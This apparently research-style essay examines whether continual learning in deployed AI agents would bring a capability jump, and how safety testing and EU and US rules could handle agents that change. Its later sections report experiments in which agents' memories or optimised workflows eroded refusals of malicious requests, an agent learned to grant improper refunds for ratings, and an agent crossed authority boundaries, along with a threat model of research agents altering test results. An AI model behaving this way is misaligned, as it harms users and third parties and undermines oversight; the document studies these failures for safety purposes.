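Sholto Douglas's forecast of a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026 is the easiest to check. With less than a month of the year left, whether it has come true depends on what counts as satisfying. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that a system that learned like a person would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and add new knowledge without overwriting the old. No published system does all this. A 2026 talk hosted by AI Engineer still describes frozen weights as normal practice. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to an inability to form new memories, though it argues that a solution may be closer than people assume. In May 2026, *What are the real problems of continual learning?* reported a growing sense that continual learning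 is one of the areas where AI is furthest behind people.

By a looser standard, Douglas was partly right. The best models now gain more from their own notes than earlier ones did, at least on Epoch AI's board game, and Cursor retrains its coding model every few hours on what users do. *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario, described something similar as a clumsy early solution, in which developers train the model further every week, and later every day, on increasing amounts of data from real work. The scenario placed this in early 2027. Cursor and Shopify did it sooner, but only for narrow products and with people in charge of the training. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, had put the chance of flexible learning on the job at 50% by the end of 2028, while Patel had said 2032. Douglas's forecast appears to have failed for the kind of learning Patel wants, although ordinary engineering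 seems to have made that failure matter somewhat less.

### A theorem and a video editor

Patel's test for 2032 is an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences, his channel and his audience as well as a person would. He no longer expects to wait that long. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* reports that by November 2026 he was predicting AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. But his example still raises the question of how AI can solve mathematical problems that defeated people for more than a century and yet be unable to do this job.

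In mid-2026, Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, discussed what it would mean if AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers (*Grant Sanderson*). Sanderson said it would depend on the proof. It might connect two existing fields, which suits a model that knows every field well. He gave the example of a number theorist who showed a formula to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who recognised it from the study of atomic nuclei. A proof of that kind would tell us little about office work, because an editor isn't held back by missing links between distant facts. If the proof required a whole new body of theory, Sanderson would be surprised not to see the same ability spread to the rest of the economy.

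A proof found with AI followed in November 2026. Whichever kind of thinking it took, proving a theorem differs from editing Patel's videos in ways unrelated to difficulty. The problem is fully stated, and the background is in published papers, most of which a model has been trained on. A proof is right or wrong, a computer can often check it, and an AI can make any number of attempts. The editor's instructions are incomplete, much of the background is in Patel's head, and each episode is released only once. The audience's reaction reflects the guest, the topic and that week's news as well as the editing.

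Mathematics and office work don't fall neatly on opposite sides of the line. Mathematicians also have to decide which ideas are worth studying, and it can take a century to find out whether they chose well, as it did with Évariste Galois's work on symmetry. They can't learn on the job from feedback that arrives after they die, so those decisions must depend on judgment acquired in some other way. Parts of Patel's production work, on the other hand, are easy to specify. In a sponsor's message for the same interview, he says he has Cursor cut the advertisements out of his episodes.

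The table applies these considerations to six kinds of work. The last column is a judgement, since nobody has measured it.

| Work | Can a developer rehearse it many times? | Can files supply what a newcomer lacks? | Does it need learning on the job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cutting advertisements out of a podcast | Yes | Yes | No |
| Matching invoices to orders | Mostly | Mostly | Probably not |
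| Maintaining an old in-house program | Partly | The code, but often not the reasons for it | Possibly |
| Editing videos for one channel | Partly | Past episodes and corrections, but not unspoken preferences | Possibly |
| Building a business | No | Only in part, as the situation keeps changing | Probably |

An agent may be able to learn what a job requires without new weights. For example, the founder of a business has to respond to what customers did last month, and an agent with good notes might manage that. Notes are most likely to be insufficient in the fourth and fifth rows, where experienced people know things they have never written down and may not be able to.

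Patel's editing work would make a good test, because he has the records. He could give the best available model all his past episodes, every draft with his corrections, the audience figures and a careful brief, then ask it to edit a new episode in a fresh session. A second copy of the same model would work for him for six months, keeping its own notes, before editing the same episode. He would judge both results blind, alongside an episode cut by his human editor. If the briefed copy did as well as the human, the work would require only good records, not learning on the job. If only the experienced copy did, Patel would have found an example of the work he describes. If both fell short, the model would lack something else, perhaps a better way to learn or just better judgment about video.

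## Deciding whether learning in deployment would compound

If the experienced copy won Patel's contest, Patel would have a better video editor, but nobody else would, and AI in general would progress at the same pace as before. A jump in a measured curve, or a lasting change in its slope, would require that what one agent learns improves other agents, and that their improvement leads to more learning.

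### The pooling loop

The loop that some people expect goes like this:

1. A developer's model works in many different jobs at once, as thousands or millions of copies.
2. Each copy learns something on its job that the model didn't know.
3. The developer pools these lessons in one model.
4. Customers give the better model more work, and harder work.
5. The extra work yields more lessons, which go into the pool.

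An invoice agent that works out how to treat partial deliveries could pass the lesson to every other copy overnight through the pool, whereas a clerk who worked it out might tell two colleagues.

Patel's June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast describes how this might look by the end of 2027. An agent works with a user for a week, and if the user gives it a thumbs up, the developer trains the week's lessons into the base model, perhaps by self-distillation. Keeping all the lessons in context would take too much memory. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, needs 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context, so a million tokens of one user's work would fill 320 gigabytes. Patel credits a similar idea to Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra, who imagines specialised agents that bring what they learn at work back to a "hive mind" model.

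Patel had argued a year earlier that one AI would in effect be learning every job in the economy, because copies of a model, unlike people, can merge what they have learned (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He called the result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". He thought such a system might quickly become a superintelligence, meaning an AI better than people at nearly everything, without further progress in algorithms. Greenblatt replied that this would happen more slowly if efficient learning takes a lot of computing power.

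The argument also assumes that lessons carry over between unlike jobs. If they do not, a model that pooled lessons from every job could still do every job, which would be extraordinary, but it would not learn each new job faster. Tests so far have found modest gains among closely related tasks, but nobody has shown that experience in one job, such as processing invoices, makes an agent better at an unlike one, such as video editing.

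### When the loop speeds up and when it runs down

The outcome depends on how much each further lesson is worth. Suppose a model has learned from a million jobs and, at its present quality, does another million a year. Count each job as one lesson, and measure quality by the amount of work customers give the model, so that a model twice as good does twice as many jobs. If *L* is the number of lessons in millions, *Q* is quality and *t* is time in years, then

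$$Q = L^{\alpha}, \qquad \frac{dL}{dt} = Q$$

Here α is the return on lessons. If α is 1, doubling the lessons doubles the quality, and if α is 0.2, doubling them improves quality by only 15%. Combining the two equations gives the speed of improvement:

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = \alpha L^{2\alpha - 1}$$

When α is below 1, each lesson improves the model less than the one before, but the model also collects lessons faster as it improves. These effects cancel out at α = 0.5, where doubling the lessons makes the model 41% better. The table starts from a quality of 1.

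| α | Improvement when lessons double | Quality after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15% | 1.16 | 1.50 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 1.50 | 3.50 | 6.00 |
| 0.75 | 68% | 1.95 | 11.4 | 42.9 |
| 1 | 100% | 2.72 | 148 | 22,026 |

With α at 0.2, the model gains 0.16 in the first year and 0.04 in the tenth, so improvement slows. With α at 0.75, improvement accelerates even though each lesson is worth less than the last. Whether improvement speeds up therefore depends on how fast the returns diminish. The trend in the last row couldn't continue in reality, because no developer can do more than all the work there is. Once a model is doing most of the work, new lessons arrive at a steady rate, and improvement slows for any α below 1.

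Nobody has measured α. Patel suspected in December 2025 that it would be low. He wrote that the first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a lot and the next thousand less, and he doubted that the millionth would see something important that all the others had missed. He guessed that the benefit might follow a power law, the form used here. The Chinchilla formula also suggests a low return, since it implies that doubling the training text removes only about 18% of the error due to limited data. But a small drop in error can be enough to make a company willing to hand over a job. In IBM's test of agents' guidelines, most of the benefit came from lessons that had appeared only once, so rare cases can matter more than Patel's example suggests.

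A developer might also get a model to learn more from each experience. Patel's June 2026 essay describes "dreaming", in which a model builds simulations of situations it has encountered and practises in them. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, works somewhat like this. It plays dozens of imagined games for each step in the real one, and Patel thinks it would probably beat a human novice after two hours on an unfamiliar Atari game. He calls the idea speculative for ordinary work because an office is much harder to simulate than a game.

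### Would the first laboratory run away?

Patel argued in December 2025 that continual learning will arrive gradually, as in-context learning did. GPT-3 showed how powerful in-context learning could be, but developers have kept improving it since. He expected some lab to release a feature called continual learning within a year, and a human-level version to take another five to ten years. He agreed with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that a complete solution appearing suddenly would end the contest between labs. But he thought rivals would see a partial solution at work, figure out how it was done and improve on it. Earlier advantages that people had expected to compound, such as chat users and synthetic data, had done little to reduce competition.

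The argument makes one prediction about the field and another about its leader. If the change arrives gradually, probably no one could name the day it happened, but progress could still accelerate. Agents could gain little from each lesson at first, then more over several years as methods improve.

A rival that copies the leader's method doesn't get the lessons the leader's model has learned. By August 2026 Patel gave this more weight. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he expects the returns to being ahead to accelerate, because the best model attracts the most complicated work and the most feedback. Labs would then feel pressure to release their best models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February and released it in June. In such a race, it would have lost four months of lessons by waiting. Patel also expects customers to become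 locked in, since changing supplier would be like dismissing an employee who has months of experience with the company.

Lock-in could slow the loop as well as protect the leader. If a company's current agent has already learned its suppliers and habits, a somewhat better model from a competitor won't win that company's work, and step 4 fails. Lessons can also leak, because competitors can copy some of the skills of a pooled model that is sold to everyone. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* mentions Anthropic's allegation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax trained models on the outputs of Anthropic's models.

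### Obstacles to pooling

Many customers will refuse to share what their agents learn. A bank, for example, has obvious reasons to keep its agent's experience out of a model that other banks use. Patel expects labs to offer discounts to customers who allow training on their sessions, and perhaps to withhold the best models from those who don't. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, thinks that organisations with records of real work have more bargaining power than they realise. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), he cites Ukraine as already using this kind of leverage.

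The economics of running models may keep some of the best lessons from being shared. A set of weights runs efficiently only if it handles many requests at once, more than 2,400 for a model like DeepSeek V3 by Patel's estimate. A person with a fully separate set of weights might need over 100 times as much computing power per request. A large company could send enough requests to run its own version efficiently, so the customers with the most valuable experience would also find it easiest to keep that experience to themselves. Small add-ons such as LoRA would reduce the efficiency gap between individuals and large companies.

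Lessons also conflict. One company wants its agent to approve partial deliveries, while another's contracts forbid them. If the developer simply trains on both, the model may end up wrong for one or unreliable for both. It has to learn which rule goes with which company, leaving little more than "check the contract" as the shared lesson. Much of what people learn at work, such as whom to ask and which records to distrust, is similarly specific to their workplace. In the toy calculation, only lessons that help elsewhere should count towards *L*, so *L* could be a small fraction of the jobs done.

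Existing systems that pool what they learn from many users avoid the problem by learning the same thing from everyone. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests edits as a programmer types, handles more than 400 million requests a day, and in every case it learns to predict which edits people accept. Patel acknowledges that combining many separately updated copies may be harder than updating one.

The hardest obstacle to overcome is the wait for results. If a thousand agents each start a business, they will produce a thousand lessons, but perhaps not for years, and none can learn from the others' results until then. Running more copies gives the developer more lessons per round but doesn't shorten the rounds. Rounds could be short for coding assistants, which get feedback within minutes, but would be long in law, politics or management, whatever the value of α.

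### The competing loop: AI that does AI research

Patel's forecast no longer depends on deployment. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects automated research to follow and to produce superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

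Patel changed his mind largely because of mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He concedes that AI has done best at problems that somebody else had already stated clearly. But he thinks this matters less in AI research, where a lab wants a method that works and can do without a new theory. As an example, he cites Sholto Douglas's view that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

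In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) lists measures that an automated researcher could try to improve: the error in predicting unseen text, the number of open mathematical problems solved, or the time needed to master an unfamiliar video game. He expects gains on such measures to spread to other tasks, as they did with the transformer, which its inventors built for translation. If so, one year could bring as much progress as came between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

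This loop avoids most of the obstacles to pooling. The lab owns the experiments, needs no customer's permission, and often gets a result within hours or days. There is also more evidence for it. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. By comparison, the measured gains from Cursor's frequent updates to Composer were mostly 2% or 3%.

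But the same question about returns applies to the research loop. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises an estimate by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, and an argument by the technology writer Ramez Naam that each further speed-up will take exponentially more computing power and money. Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of the tasks that agents can reliably do inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than well-known forecasts implied.

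Success also varies a lot by task. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code to serve models, and the company says people remain central to the work. Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) answers no, based on early evidence. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, gives a likely reason in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026): a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive, because the tasks the model does badly then limit the pace of the work.

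Informed people still disagree widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

### Unnecessary, a product of research, or a separate route?

If research can produce superintelligence by itself, learning on the job may not be a threshold. Patel rejected this possibility in December 2025. He found it implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would discover the algorithm for human-like learning, which people had failed to find for most of a century.

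Kokotajlo had already answered this in a reply to the June 2025 essay. He expected AI that codes better than any person to speed up research, and flexible on-the-job learning to follow within the same year. Greenblatt likewise expected AI research to be fully automated before AI could learn from experience as efficiently as the best people. On this view, on-the-job learning would come from AI-driven research. Patel's November list of measures fits this view well, since an AI that masters unfamiliar games quickly has become a better learner.

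The events of 2026 favour Kokotajlo's order. AI sped up research and solved famous problems while, as Patel says, it still couldn't do his video editor's job. But research may still stall if AI can't learn in deployment. When asked why superintelligence might not have arrived by 2036, Millidge gave as his default explanation that training in simulations fails to carry over to reality and continual learning remains unsolved, although he thought this unlikely. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects AI to make experiments much easier without making models "dramatically different in nature".

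Learning in deployment would also remain a route to improvement separate from automated research. Patel's original argument needed no new algorithms once models could learn well, so the pooling loop could continue after research had slowed. Automated research could also come first and find a better way for models to learn, so that they learn more from every job. The visible jump in capability would then come from research, and deployment would spread it to more kinds of work.

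### Can a laboratory learn what it hasn't met?

Reed makes the fullest case that the research loop isn't enough on its own. He argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that labs lack the material to practise on. Programmers leave behind the actual code, but for most other work the internet holds only descriptions and advice. Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples of the work itself. A model trained on every biography of a president still has no record of the moment-by-moment decisions that won the elections.

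Reed doesn't think simulation can fill the gap, because some facts come into existence only when people act. Nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until somebody offers it to them. He compares an isolated superintelligence to himself preparing for the board game *Twilight Imperium*. He plans for weeks, and the other players ruin the plan within minutes. He thinks an AI that improved only against a lab's tests would mostly get better at those tests. On SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

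Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argues the opposite in *Transformer*, saying that an AI that could quickly learn law, *Pokémon* and drug discovery in digital form would probably have found a general way of learning. It might then need only a little real experience in each new field, just as a teenager needs only about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive.

Reed replies that a lab can't develop or judge such a learning method without a varied set of real problems, like the one evolution had. But people learn to handle cars and contracts, which weren't among evolution's problems, so a way of learning can carry over to problems very different from the ones that shaped it. It's unclear whether a lab's simulated tasks are varied enough, and Davidson's example assumes the ability in dispute.

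Reed's argument about what happens next is stronger. Even an excellent learner has to find out what a particular court or market is like, and some of that takes time that more computing can't shorten. If he is right, AI will reach general ability mainly by learning from deployment, which he describes as a grind of deployment, finding customers and collecting data. That progress would be slow, which makes a sudden jump less likely.

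### Jobs follow a slower curve

Even a sudden jump in AI ability might not change employment suddenly. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that no milestone in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. He separates four stages: better models, products built on them, early adoption, and the reorganisation of work around them. He expects the last to take decades. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric generators. The large gains came after about 40 years, when they had rearranged whole factories and changed how they trained and hired workers.

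Narayanan says his framework holds unless some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes future effects unlike past ones. He takes that possibility seriously but says he isn't very worried about it.

Slow adoption would also hold back the pooling loop, because agents can't learn from work they aren't given. Patel thinks people use slow adoption as an excuse for models that aren't good enough. An AI with human-like abilities could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and the company could hire another copy of an agent it already trusted, without the usual risk of a bad hire. The electric motor is an imperfect precedent because it couldn't learn how a factory worked, while an agent that learns a company's habits could start without a reorganisation. But if the larger gains come from reorganising, as they did with electricity, companies will still have to work out how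 to do it, and those gains may arrive on Narayanan's timescale.

### What would favour a jump over a slope

Several measurements would help to tell the two apart:

| Measurement | Favours a slope | Favours a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement each time the number of pooled jobs doubles | Shrinks as the pool grows | Stays large as the pool grows |
| The same model trained with and without deployment data | A small, steady difference | A difference that widens with each round |
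| Lessons from one occupation | Help mainly in that occupation | Help in unrelated occupations |
| Jobs with slow feedback | Improve much later than coding | Improve soon after coding does |
| A rival that copies the method | Catches up within months | Falls further behind for lack of lessons |

The comparison with and without deployment data matters most, because AI research is speeding up at the same time. If models improved twice as fast in 2027, the cause could be pooled experience, automated research or more computing power, and the curve alone wouldn't show which. EdgeBench's trend in learning speed has the same limitation, since it compares successive models. A developer could isolate the effect of experience by training two versions from the same starting point with equal computing power, replacing the deployment data in one with the best other data available, and repeating the comparison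 over several rounds. A widening gap between the versions would be good evidence of compounding, even if it started small.

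## Deciding whether safety tests and rules should treat it as a threshold

Even an agent that learns slowly and shares nothing it learns with others can come to behave differently from the version that passed its safety tests, so rule-makers don't need evidence that its improvements compound before they act.

### How a test result goes out of date

Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that testing a model before release works only because the developer then ships the same model. Its example is a coding assistant that refuses to help with attacks on software. Some users object, and many of them really are security professionals, so a model that learns from user satisfaction gradually refuses less. The test results then no longer describe the model, even though nobody attacked it. *What happens after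 we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote abstract, raises the same problem for alignment methods, many of which assume a single static model.

New notes in an agent's memory can make a safety test out of date, just as changes to its weights can. The Oxford post is about changes to weights, and it treats memory as an easier case because the owner can delete harmful text.

| What changed | Can an inspector read it? | Can the owner undo one lesson? | How does it reach other users? |
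|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Yes | Usually, by deleting the entry | Only through a shared store |
| Skills and harness code | Yes, though flaws may be hard to spot | Usually, unless other code depends on it | When someone shares or installs it |
| One customer's add-on weights | No | Rarely, but the owner can remove the whole add-on | Only if the vendor copies or merges it |
| Shared weights | No | Rarely, so the vendor restores an earlier version | With the next update |

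Human approval therefore means different things for notes and for weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly, without training. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, while three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them. The researchers want a person to approve every model made this way. A person can read a new note about partial deliveries and judge whether it makes sense, but can judge edited weights only by their test results, so that approval is only as reliable as the tests.

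### Experiments in which experience made agents less safe

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work on ordinary software problems for three rounds and write down strategies from its attempts. The agent's weights didn't change. When they then asked it for malicious code, it refused 99.4% of requests without its notes and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% without the notes to 20.6% with them.

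The team also simulated a customer-service agent for 100 conversations, giving it ten test requests after every ten conversations. It behaved steadily until conversation 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had come to associate refunds with high ratings. With so few test requests, the exact timing means little. But an invoice agent could learn a similar habit from a supplier who thanks it for paying quickly.

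In another test, Shao and colleagues wrote the past experiences themselves, so that an action that had worked well before would be wrong in the new case. For example, a medical agent whose reassuring replies had been well received told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Seven leading models of 2025 made such choices about 72% of the time with these memories and never without them. Misleading records can therefore strongly influence a model's choices, though real work may rarely produce records this misleading.

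Longer prompts can also change how a model behaves, so some of the effect might come from the amount of text rather than its content. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents gathered experience only from harmless web and household tasks, then received harmful requests. For comparison, the researchers removed the experience and padded the instructions to the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded in one browser test.

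| Model | No experience | With experience | Padded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Padding made almost no difference, so the content of the experience caused the effect. Claude's five-point rise could by itself be due to chance, but in a related experiment with a fixed memory, seven models became less safe on all three tests, giving 21 comparisons in the same direction.

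Zhao and colleagues think this happens because records of harmless work describe how to continue and finish a task, but never when to stop. Giving the agent more of these records at once made it less safe, even though each was harmless by itself, so checking them one by one would not have revealed the problem.

Some of the apparent loss of safety was a gain in competence. In the household test, between 18% and 39% of the newly unsafe responses, depending on the model, occurred mainly because experience had corrected the agent's output format. Those agents had previously failed to carry out the harmful request because they couldn't produce a valid command. The harm is the same either way, but better refusal training wouldn't have prevented this change in score, so testers should record gains in competence separately from losses of safety.

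Changes to the harness can have the same effect. Shao and colleagues ran an automated optimiser on a coding workflow for 20 rounds. In the resulting workflow, the model made three attempts and a further step chose among them. This looked harmless, but refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step tended to choose detailed answers, which are usually more harmful when the request is for malware.

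They also found less safe behaviour in models that had trained on tasks they set themselves. After such training, an agent that operates a computer stopped avoiding phishing sites. Another model's safety score rose only from 59.5% to 62.75% after a round of safety training, still below its score before it trained on its own tasks.

Their evidence on self-written tools is weaker. Agents wrote a tool for one job and reused it on a similar job with a security risk, and on average 65.5% of the second jobs went wrong. The experiment didn't compare them with agents that wrote a new tool for each job, so the result may only show that these models write insecure code.

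All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resists attempts to talk it out of its rules much better than its predecessor, including over long runs, so a current agent might lose less. The size of the effect needs to be measured again, but its direction was consistent enough that a vendor shouldn't assume the effect is gone.

### When correction makes an agent safer

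A frozen agent repeats its dangerous mistakes until somebody changes it. If the invoice agent pays a forged invoice because the bank details looked plausible, a frozen copy will pay the next one too, but an agent that learns can start checking new bank details by telephone the same afternoon. MetaClaw's simulated office worker learned a similar safeguard, backing up files before changing them.

The drift experiments mostly left out such lessons. Zhao and colleagues also tried a more realistic mixture of harmful and harmless tasks. Records of having refused reduced the agents' unsafe behaviour, even alongside records of having complied, but also made them refuse harmless requests. After encountering a few frauds, an invoice agent might start holding up honest suppliers' payments, protecting the company's money at the suppliers' expense.

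An easier remedy is to tell the agent how to use its memories. When Shao and colleagues instructed their coding agent to treat its notes as references and make its own decision, harmful responses fell from 20.6% to 13.1% and refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. The agent had refused almost everything before it took any notes, so the instruction restored less than a third of the lost refusals.

Whether experience makes an agent safer probably depends on what people correct. If the accountant complains only about late payments, the agent will learn to pay. If she also rejects improper payments and explains why, the agent gets lessons that are missing from records of harmless tasks. None of these experiments followed an agent for months under such ordinary supervision, so the balance between the two effects is unknown.

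### What the companies' frameworks track

The three largest American developers have policies that tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities. On AI that improves AI, all three concentrate on research:

- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The April 2025 version set the High level for self-improvement at a model as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical meant fully automated AI research, or an equivalent acceleration.
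- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has its trigger for dramatically faster AI progress.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, has levels for models that greatly accelerate AI development or can replace a team of AI researchers.

None of these makes learning after deployment a category of its own, but they can still cover it indirectly. OpenAI's 2025 framework applies to a significant change in how the company deploys a model, if earlier safety reports no longer apply as a result. Anthropic's policy once called for a new assessment when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Since February 2026, the company has committed to publishing risk reports every three to six months. A model that learned every day could trigger a new review under either approach, but the review wouldn't necessarily examine what any one customer's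 agent had learned.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a High rating in the self-improvement category. TheZvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists the five tests behind the rating. The model has to find out why a research experiment failed, write a faster calculation for an OpenAI chip, shorten the training of a small language model, improve an already trained model on a chosen task, and build good predictors from competition data.

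These are sensible tests of whether a model can help build its successor. None compares an agent that has experience with a copy that has none, so a model could rate High and still forget everything between sessions. A headline that GPT-6.2 Astra is High for "self-improvement" is therefore not evidence of whether it improves on the job.

The two risks overlap in one respect. The card's threat model includes a research agent that alters test results or training data, so that the damage passes unnoticed into later models. An agent that writes misleading notes for its own later sessions does something similar on a small scale. OpenAI also wants the law to require labs to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement. Such reports would miss a customer's agent whose notes had made it careless.

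OpenAI has begun to test persistence, which is closer to the question. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers "dots", always-on agents that keep working between requests. In one test, a dot did a first task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one, and nobody told it when the limits of its authority changed. OpenAI found no severe breaches, but moderate ones, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, appeared in 8.6% of the shorter runs and 19.7% of the longer ones.

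A longer run also gives the agent more chances to cross a boundary. If every task carried the same risk, 8.6% over seven tasks would become about 14% over twelve, so the extra tasks could explain roughly half of the rise. The rest may come from accumulated context making the boundaries harder to keep. The test doesn't isolate the effect of learning, because it doesn't compare the agent with a copy that starts the last task fresh.

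Developers may also struggle to monitor what an agent learns. When an agent uses tools, OpenAI monitors its work for signs that it is exceeding its instructions, and can pause the conversation. But some API requests have no persistent identifier, so the monitor can't link them into one history. If the invoice vendor keeps the notes on its own servers and sends each job separately, it could notice the agent's behavior drifting over six months much more easily than OpenAI could.

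### European and American rules for systems that change

The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system includes software that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning that it can learn and change while in use. Adapting brings no duties by itself, because the duties depend mainly on what the system is for. The Act lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants and judging whether a person is creditworthy. Matching a company's invoices to its orders isn't among them, so the agent could rewrite its notes every hour without coming under the Act's rules for high-risk systems that learn.

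Suppose the company also has the agent decide which self-employed customers may pay later. This probably counts as judging creditworthiness, so the provider would have to deal with feedback loops, where a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, the agent might refuse credit to young traders and keep recording them as unproven because they never had a chance to repay. The provider would also have to monitor the agent's performance after sale.

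A "substantial modification" would require a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if it changes the system's intended purpose, or if it was unplanned and affects the system's compliance. For systems that keep learning, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment.

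If the documents state that the agent will learn each customer's usual payment dates, and set limits on how its performance may change, learning those dates needs no new assessment. If the agent starts to treat certain postcodes as a sign of bad debt, that change probably does need one. But the agent makes such a change by writing a note during its ordinary work, and nobody submits it for approval, so the provider learns of it only if its monitoring is good enough.

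The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models wouldn't fill the gap. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally becomes responsible as a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Training a LoRA add-on for one customer uses a tiny fraction of that, and saving notes uses no training computation at all.

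American medical-device law handles planned changes in more detail. Under a 2022 statute, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, gives a protocol for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA's guidance allows for automatic updates and updates that differ between sites, so a plan could in principle cover software that adapts to each hospital.

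The vendor could borrow this format, although the FDA doesn't regulate invoice processing. Its plan might allow the agent to add rules for reading a supplier's documents but forbid it to raise its own payment limit. The protocol would require testing each new rule on 500 stored invoices, 50 of them fraudulent, and the agent could use the rule only if it caught at least as many frauds with the rule as without it. The risk assessment would cover what happens if a bad rule passes the test, including how fast the company could recover the money.

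A plan of this kind suits changes that the vendor can describe beforehand, but much of the appeal of a learning agent is that it picks up things nobody thought of. The vendor can't list those in advance, but it can specify which parts of the agent may change and what test every change must pass. That would be looser than listing the changes, and a regulator might reasonably refuse it for an insulin pump and accept it for an accounts department.

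### A fixed trigger or repeated tests

Patel expects this problem to spread to every leading model. In his August 2026 predictions for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he imagines a base model that changes every day in response to millions of sessions. There would then be no distinct period between training and deployment, and checks made in that period would lose most of their purpose. Patel proposes monthly or quarterly risk inspections if governments want to evaluate developers at all, and he thinks it unwise to fix a regulatory regime now.

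He also expects alignment research to change, since most current techniques are designed to make models with frozen weights behave well. A model that learns from all its users could pick up a hidden malicious instruction from one and carry it to the rest. AI systems would also become less alike as their experiences differed, so results from testing one copy would apply less to another. Patel compares aligning such systems to raising children, who will meet bad ideas after they leave home and need enough sense to deal with them.

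Patel is right that a single check before release won't be enough for such a model. The argument against regulating now is weaker, because the EU Act and the FDA's plans both allow for systems that change, and uncertainty about the technology is a reason to write rules that don't depend on one design. A quarterly inspection could also miss a great deal. The simulated service agent went wrong within ten conversations, and a busy agent might have that many in a morning.

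A fixed trigger for safety tests is simple because everyone would know whether it applied. But a law that required full tests for any agent that keeps lessons between sessions would cover an agent that had stored only its user's time zone. A trigger limited to changes in weights would miss the coding agent that stopped refusing because of its notes, and one based on improved performance would miss agents that got worse.

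Testing an agent in proportion to how much it has changed fits the evidence better. The Oxford post suggests a similar approach, with limits on how far a system may drift from its tested state, new tests when it exceeds those limits, and detailed logs of what it learned. The invoice agent's vendor might use a schedule like this one.

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| A note on where one supplier prints order numbers | Log it and include it in the next routine test |
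| A rule that allows payments the agent used to flag | Test it on stored invoices, including frauds, before use |
| New weights or harness code | Repeat the full safety tests before use |
| Lessons passed to other customers' agents | Repeat the full tests, then release to a few customers first |

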